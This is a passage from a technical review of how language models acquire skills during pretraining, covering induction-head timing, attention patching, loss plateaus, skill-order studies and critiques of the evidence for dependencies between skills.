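The correlation of .986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates how good the formula is. The number of tokens is the number of updates times batch size times context length, so the predicted and observed values share a large factor, batch size times context length, known in advance. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance, which is still impressive for a formula with two inputs.

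Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide. A model 100 times larger could form them anywhere from 45 percent earlier to 78 percent later. The Pythia models can't narrow this range much because their checkpoints around the predicted time are far apart, at steps 256, 512 and 1,000.

The effect of context length might also reverse. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time to form an induction head in a minimal two-layer model grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would quadruple the time, whereas the formula predicts 35 percent fewer updates. In the minimal model, each sequence is a list of pairs followed by one question, so a longer list only makes the right pair harder to find. In ordinary text, a longer context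 also provides more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off and that the difficulty of finding the right token then dominates. The table fits this suspicion, since going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 at a batch of 16 saved only about 11 percent of the updates.

The training text affects whether induction heads form at all. In text that Aoyama and colleagues generated from word-pair statistics, the heads formed when 10 percent of the tokens had occurred before and 30 percent of those were followed by the same token as last time. They didn't form when the two percentages were swapped, although the total number of repeated pairs was the same. Repetition seems to help mainly when it reliably predicts the next token.

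The attention score also rises slightly before the model gets better at completing repeated sequences. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, separate fits put the rise in attention at about 2,800 updates, the improvement in the correct token's average rank at 3,400, and that in accuracy at 9,200. Most of the delay in accuracy therefore comes from its all-or-nothing scoring. For Pythia's settings, the three fits give 390, 320 and 450 updates, which are too close to establish an order.

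### Single prompts break at scattered times

Dates for single prompts vary far more. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The dates for a repeated-string prompt were scattered across training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Results were similar for a prompt that has the model continue a numbered list and for one where it has to name the person who receives something, "Mary" rather than "John".

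This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that the date varied by at most about 16 percent between seeds and detected no effect of size. Neither study resolves the conflict, so the explanation below is an inference from how the two studies measured their dates.

The formula gives the time at which a general mechanism appears, measured by when the best head in the model begins to attend to the right place in random repeated text. Nearly all training text contains repetition, so training favors such a head to a similar degree in every seed, and it doesn't matter which head it is. The timing of a break on a single prompt depends on much more. The correct token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, which may require several heads to work together. The model also has to copy even where another continuation might seem more likely. Baherwani and colleagues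 speculate that models may learn an algorithm all at once but learn when to apply it at different times for different prompts.

Two of their results support this explanation. Different copying prompts broke at different steps within the same run, which wouldn't happen if only the formation of a general induction head mattered. The prompt closest to plain induction, where the model has to complete a word it has already seen, broke early even in small models.

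Measuring prefix-matching scores in the same 50 runs would test the explanation. If the scores rise at nearly the same step in every seed while the dates for single prompts remain scattered, the explanation is probably right. Part of the conflict may also arise because the formula's seed comparison used only three seeds.

### Copying attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention accounts for the jumps. They took the last checkpoint before a break and the first one after it, and ran both on the same prompt. A head's output is *SV*, where *S* contains its attention weights and *V* contains the vectors it moves between positions. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced *S* with the weights *S*′ from the later one and left everything else unchanged, including *V*.

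They first replaced the attention of one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the attention of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, and replacing fewer recovered less. In the string-copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention, one to attend to the previous token and the other to attend to the token that the model should copy.

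This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed apart from the attention patterns. Its later layers and readout could produce the right answer once the right information reached them. The break on these prompts therefore differs from the early delay in verb agreement, where none of the other readouts that He and colleagues tried could decode the hidden states from step 512.

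But the experiment doesn't show that the change began in those heads. A head computes its attention weights from the hidden states it receives, so *S*′ reflects everything that the later checkpoint does in the layers below. In the prompt about John and Mary, one head placed much of its attention on "John" before the break and nearly all of it on "Mary" afterwards. Forcing the earlier checkpoint to attend to "Mary" solves the hard part of the problem for it. The change could have begun in an earlier layer that identifies the right name.

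The recovery may also be less specific than it looks, because Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads on the same prompt they used to measure it. They also left out heads that had come to attend more to the first token from every position. Many of the most influential heads did this, and their patterns are hard to interpret. Useful controls would be to test the chosen heads on new prompts and compare them with random sets of 16. The reverse experiment, putting the old attention patterns into the later checkpoint, would test whether the model needs the new ones.

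Even a perfect result would not explain why the attention changed when it did. To study this, researchers have used small tasks for which they know the right attention pattern in advance.

### Learning one row at a time

Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to turn 16 input bits into 16 output bits:

output = *A* × input (mod 2)

Each row of the matrix *A* picks three input bits, and the corresponding output bit is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. If a row picks bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output bit is 0. To predict that output bit, the model has to attend to exactly those three positions.

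The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. Each drop came from a single output bit, so the model was learning the matrix one row at a time. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the right positions for one row. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times, much like the Pythia runs with single prompts.

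Models learn this task abruptly partly because a partial solution earns no credit. A model that attends to two of the three bits still has to guess, just as a model that has the carry but lacks one of the digits can't add. The number of possible sets of positions also varies, from 560 for three bits out of 16 to 12,870 for eight, but there is only one set for all 16. This fits the finding that patterns covering about half of the input were the hardest to learn.

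Adding a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions removed the plateau. With eight bits per row, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000. Finding the right positions was the bottleneck here. This may not carry over to induction heads, because the right positions in this task are the same for every input, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in each text.

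### Gradual progress behind a flat loss

An induction head can also form abruptly because its parts depend on each other. Muşat and colleagues use a minimal model in which three numbers describe the whole mechanism. One controls how strongly the first head attends to the previous token, one how strongly the second head uses that information, and one how strongly the result affects the model's output. Muşat and colleagues proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order in a simplified setting.

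A simpler, made-up example shows how such dependence produces a plateau. Suppose a skill is the product of three strengths. Each strength starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two.

| Time | Each strength | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1 |

By time 90, each strength has grown tenfold, but the skill is still close to zero. It develops almost completely in the next nine units of time. The same rule applies before and after time 90.

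Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, observed hidden progress of this kind in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. The model reads 16 numbers and has to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 9, 16, the output begins 5, 14, 8. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of the head's total attention that fell on the right positions. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely moved. The share later reached about 0.8.

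During the plateau, the model got the first output right, since that only requires copying a number. Otherwise it mostly repeated the same output, and its hidden states at different positions were nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu also found both patterns early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, though this doesn't show that slow progress in attention was the cause there.

They did test the cause in the small model. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. They also started new runs with some weights fixed at their final values. When they fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine attention, the model learned the rest quickly and without a significant plateau. When they fixed only the embeddings and readout, or only the feed-forward layer (which processes each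 position separately), the plateau remained.

In this task, the internal change is therefore gradual and begins before the behaviour suddenly changes. The attention changes in Pythia look abrupt, but they could also have developed gradually between two checkpoints.

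## What the order of breaks says about skills

Researchers can rank dozens of skills by when they appear in a single training run. The order is fairly similar across models, but there is much less evidence that the early skills make the later ones possible.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues call this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis. It predicts that models acquire skills in a shared order, and that no skill appears before the simpler skills it combines. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters.

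One study tested public checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion training tokens. Its main analysis counts a task as learned at the first checkpoint with an accuracy above 80 percent. Copying came first, followed by many simple string operations. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. Even Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of .87.

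These correlations may overstate how well the orders agree, because all tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same half of the tasks and learn the other half in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still average about .86, or about .57 if they failed to learn the same quarter instead. Some of the agreement could therefore come from the models failing on the same tasks, and correlating only the tasks that both models learned would show how much.

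The agreement is also much weaker when the pass mark is a share of each model's best score. Two invented models show how this can reorder the tasks:

| Model and task | 20B tokens | 40B | 60B | 80B | 100B | Reaches 50% | Reaches half of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, copying | .60 | .90 | .95 | .95 | .95 | 20B | 20B |
| Strong, plurals | .20 | .40 | .60 | .80 | .90 | 60B | 60B |
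| Strong, translation | .05 | .10 | .30 | .50 | .80 | 80B | 80B |
| Weak, copying | .30 | .55 | .70 | .80 | .90 | 40B | 40B |
| Weak, plurals | .10 | .20 | .35 | .52 | .60 | 80B | 60B |
| Weak, translation | .03 | .04 | .04 | .04 | .04 | Never | 20B |

With the fixed pass mark, both models learn copying first, then plurals, then translation, so the correlation between their orders is 1. With the relative pass mark, translation becomes the weak model's first skill, although the model gets only 3 percent of the words right, and the correlation falls to −0.5.

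### Composite tasks and their parts

Liu and colleagues report 76 cases of a composite task and its two components. The composite appeared no earlier than either component in 54 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in 3. The paper lists only 38 composite tasks, so some probably count more than once. If the three tasks appeared in random order without ties, the composite would come last in only a third of cases, or about 25, so 54 is well above chance.

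However, the scoring alone would produce much of this pattern. If a model forms "running" and capitalises correctly 80 percent of the time each, with independent errors, it would write "RUNNING" correctly only 64 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent on the composite task, it needs about 89 percent on each part. The composite would therefore cross the threshold last even if all three abilities had been improving together from the start.

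Ties and failures also count as support for the hypothesis. A composite task counts as "no earlier" than its parts if it crosses the threshold at the same checkpoint as they do, or if the model never learns it. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks ask for the answer spelled backwards, and accuracy on those mostly stayed at zero throughout training.

The 22 exceptions are more informative, because a model that can already do the composite task can't have needed the component, at least in the form the test measures. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The separate test for that skill uses a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks use a single word. The separate test may be harder, in which case we can learn little from these three cases about how the skills relate.

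### Predicting a learning curve from task vectors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that look similar inside a model have similar learning curves. They represented each task as a vector, which for most models is the average hidden state at the last token of the prompt, over prompts the model answers correctly. They left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at every checkpoint from the other tasks' accuracies, with weights based on the similarities between vectors.

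Across nine models and 26 composite tasks, the predictions had a mean *R*² between .68 and .84 and an average error between 7 and 20 percentage points. When composite tasks were predicted from simple tasks only, the average error more than doubled, from 11 points to 24. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components don't capture, though it may only be the extra difficulty of getting two steps right.

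The *R*² values are weaker evidence than they look. They are squared correlations, which don't measure whether the predicted curve has the right height, and any two rising curves correlate. With 20 checkpoints, a straight line and a sudden jump halfway through the run have an *R*² of .75, so a predicted curve can have a similar value and still put the break in the wrong place. The average error is more useful.

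Researchers also can't use the method to forecast when a model will acquire a skill it still lacks, because the method requires prompts that the model already gets right. And it needs the other tasks' accuracy at a checkpoint to predict accuracy on one task at that same checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are too far apart to date early skills. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, which is about 9,500 steps in Pythia. Induction heads, verb agreement and the main rise in BLiMP accuracy all fall within the first such interval, so checkpoints this far apart would not show their order. (They also report sampling about 20 checkpoints per model, which would be 50 billion tokens apart if spread evenly over a trillion tokens.) Their results therefore order skills only by broad periods of training.

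### Phases that simple statistics describe

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracks the probabilities that models assign to ordinary words, rather than performance on chosen tasks. It uses 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These models include Pythia and GPT-2 models, as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use standard attention. The test words come from tens of thousands of sentences that don't occur in the training text.

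They compared each model's log-probability for a word with three simple predictors. The first is the word's overall frequency. The second is its n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the preceding few words in a large body of text. For a 5-gram, these are the four words before it:

*P*(are | keys to the cabinet) = count("keys to the cabinet are") / count("keys to the cabinet")

If the full sequence never occurs, the calculation falls back on a shorter one, with a penalty. The third predictor is how similar the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, based on word vectors from a separate program. A regression then gives each predictor a weight at every checkpoint:

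log *P*(word) ≈ *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> · log frequency + *b*<sub>2</sub> · log 5-gram probability + *b*<sub>3</sub> · similarity

The weights changed in the same way in all the models:

- **Phase 1.** The weight on frequency rises steeply, and the weight on similarity also rises. The weight on 5-grams stays near zero or dips slightly below it.
- **Phase 2.** The weight on frequency falls while the weight on 5-grams rises.
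- **Phase 3.** The weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

The models' correlations with n-grams also peaked in order of length, with single words first, then pairs, then triples. The three predictors explained at most 86 to 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. After the first 128 steps, they always explained at least half.

Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onward their log-probabilities correlated at .93 or more. A phase that occurs in all three can't depend on a mechanism that only transformers have, so the training text and the task of predicting the next word are more likely causes.

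But the high percentages don't show that the models work like n-gram tables. A model that understood every sentence would also give high probabilities to words that often follow the preceding four, because those words are usually right. The fit was also worst for the largest Pythia models late in training, when they had begun to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks, so the three predictors leave out something that matters for benchmark scores.

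Other evidence mostly supports a progression from simple statistics to structure. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models rely at first on which words are present, then behave more like n-gram models, and later become more sensitive to sentence structure. By contrast, *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on small artificial languages learned the most global pattern first and more local ones later. Models may learn local statistics first from natural text because these greatly reduce the loss, but this need not be true for an artificial language.

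### A grammatical rule or a better n-gram guess

Michaelov and colleagues note that benchmark scores mostly rise after models have learned 5-grams, and they ask whether models must learn 5-grams first. A jump in accuracy on a grammar test may not mark when the model learned the rule, because the model may only have become better at guessing from the last few words.

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" doesn't separate these explanations well, because "keys" is among the last four words, which a 5-gram model uses. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the last four words are "to the old cabinet", so a 5-gram model will probably predict "is". A language model that predicts "are" must have used more than those four words.

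A grammar test needs such matched alternatives because the probability of a single sentence is a poor indicator of whether it is grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compared 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When the sentences weren't paired, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones overlapped widely, since probability also depends on what a sentence is about. The two sentences of a minimal pair mean nearly the same thing, so comparing them largely removes the effect of subject matter.

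Minimal pairs don't remove the influence of n-grams, though. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests, in several languages, words such as "ever" and "any", which normally need a negative or similar context. Its 5-gram models averaged 63.2 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. On such a test, a language model could rise 13 points above chance without learning anything that a 5-gram model lacks.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by running an n-gram model on every pair and splitting the test by its answers. In an invented test with 1,000 pairs, the n-gram model prefers the right sentence in 600 and the wrong one in 400:

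| What the language model has learned | Accuracy on the 600 pairs | Accuracy on the 400 pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only n-gram statistics | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| The grammatical rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall curve rises twice, and the first rise is unrelated to the rule. Accuracy on the 400 pairs falls and then recovers, and the start of the recovery is a better estimate of when the model learns the rule. A dip like this would also fit the early wrong preferences that Manna and colleagues found in BLiMP.

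Some existing tests contain pairs that mislead n-gram models. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) includes pairs on binding, the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to. Its 5-gram models mostly scored 43 to 46 percent on them, significantly worse than guessing, even after training on 100 million words. Transformers scored above chance on the test as a whole after only 10 million words. Pairs that n-gram models get wrong are better for dating than pairs on which they guess, because relying on n-gram statistics would lower a language model's accuracy. The model could still use another shortcut, such as matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, so the pairs have to vary in other ways too.

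### One fact, six ways of asking

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model becomes able to answer different kinds of question about a fact at the same point in training. They tracked 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, most about 14,000 steps apart, and asked about each fact in six formats.

A fact counts as available in a format at the first checkpoint where the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings, exceeds 0.6. The model counts as able to use a format once a quarter of the facts are available in it. If all formats drew on one store of facts, then

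expected date = the later of (first date in any other format, date at which the model can use this format)

Suppose a model has been able to answer open questions since step 85,000, and at step 200,000 it can identify a particular fact in multiple choice. It should then be able to give that fact in answer to an open question by step 200,000. If it can't do so until step 300,000, the fact has emerged late.

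| Format | Model can use it from | Facts available by the expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | Step 70,000 | 32% |
| Filling in a blank | Step 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72% |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two | Step 868,000 | 42% |
| Judging a statement true or false | The long-context stage, after main pretraining | 65% |

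Overall, 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format failed in the smaller model, and 50.3 percent failed in OLMo-3.1-32B. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly affected the smaller model's figure, but raising it to 0.8 lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5 percent.

A shared store could still explain some of these failures if facts grow stronger gradually. A weak trace of "Paris" may be enough to pick it from four cities but not to produce it from the whole vocabulary. The direction of the failures fits this account. Apart from true-or-false judgements, facts that a model could first pick out from options appeared on time in other formats in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 percent for facts it could produce itself. But giving each fact a single strength doesn't easily explain why facts that a model could already produce as sentence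 completions were late in other formats in 6 to 38 percent of cases.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched four finished models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, for small sets of components specific to one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, disabling such a set lowered accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent. It changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most 8 percent. Because the search explicitly rewarded this separation, the result shows that format-specific components exist but does not rule out that the formats also share components.

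A claim that a model "has" a fact from a given step is therefore incomplete unless it names the question format. A researcher can check, for example, that a model answers open questions about the capital of France from step 85,000. That result doesn't settle whether the model could pick out Paris earlier, or could judge a statement about it only much later.

### From order to dependence

The weakest inference comes from a single run in which skill A appears before skill B. If the dates are reliable, A can't have needed B, at least at the level the test requires, but the order doesn't show that B needed A. Elhelo and colleagues have this kind of evidence, with one run per model size, as do Manna and colleagues, with a single seed.

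If skill A comes before skill B in every run, the order is unlikely to be due to chance, but B may not depend on A. The most obvious other explanation is frequency. Models learn common words before rare ones, which doesn't mean that a model has to know "the" before it can learn "walrus". Skills can also improve side by side at different speeds. Suppose accuracy starts at 50 percent and rises by two points per thousand steps for A and by one point for B. A will reach 60 percent at step 5,000 and B at step 10,000 in every run, even if neither affects the other. *Language acquisition* (2023) found a similar pattern in 64 grammar tests. It sorted them into early, middle and late groups, yet 95 percent of the tests in all three groups were already improving within the first 300 steps.

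An intervention can provide stronger evidence that one skill depends on another, but only if it targets the supposed prerequisite. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logic before any ordinary text. On 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, they report that it reached a mean accuracy of 80 percent 36 billion tokens sooner than a model without the logic training. (The comparison model finished at 77.3 percent, so it either fell back after reaching 80 percent or never reached it.) Each condition used only one seed, so some of the difference could be luck. Even if the difference is real, it shows that earlier training can change when many skills appear, but not which of those skills depend on each other.

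The strongest evidence that skill B depends on skill A comes from preventing A and checking whether B still appears. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to add numbers but replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even though none of them depends on the thousands digit in ordinary arithmetic. The order in which a model has to learn the digits can therefore differ from the order in which a textbook method computes them, which is a reason not to assume that the components of a composite task are its prerequisites. However, the random digits could have disrupted training in general, and randomising a different digit would test that.

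| Inference | What it rules out | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A came before B in one run | That A needed B | Elhelo and colleagues; Manna and colleagues |
| A comes before B in every run | Also that the order was chance | Michaelov and colleagues, for the order in which n-gram correlations peak; *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, approximately; Liu and colleagues, approximately and across models rather than seeds |
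| Blocking A blocks B | Also that B develops normally without A, if the intervention affects only A | *Shattered Compositionality*; Chen and colleagues in part, since penalising syntactic attention in BERT lowered grammar scores without reducing them to chance |

Şahin and colleagues also ran a blocking experiment, but their model still learned from few-shot examples with most of its copying suppressed. Such a result is weaker evidence when the block is incomplete. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained small chess models without the targets for positions in which the king is in check, then restored those targets. Models that had kept 3 percent of the targets then needed a quarter as much training to learn the skill as models that had kept none. If a little of A's training signal gets through, a model may learn enough of A to support B,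 and B will wrongly seem independent of A.
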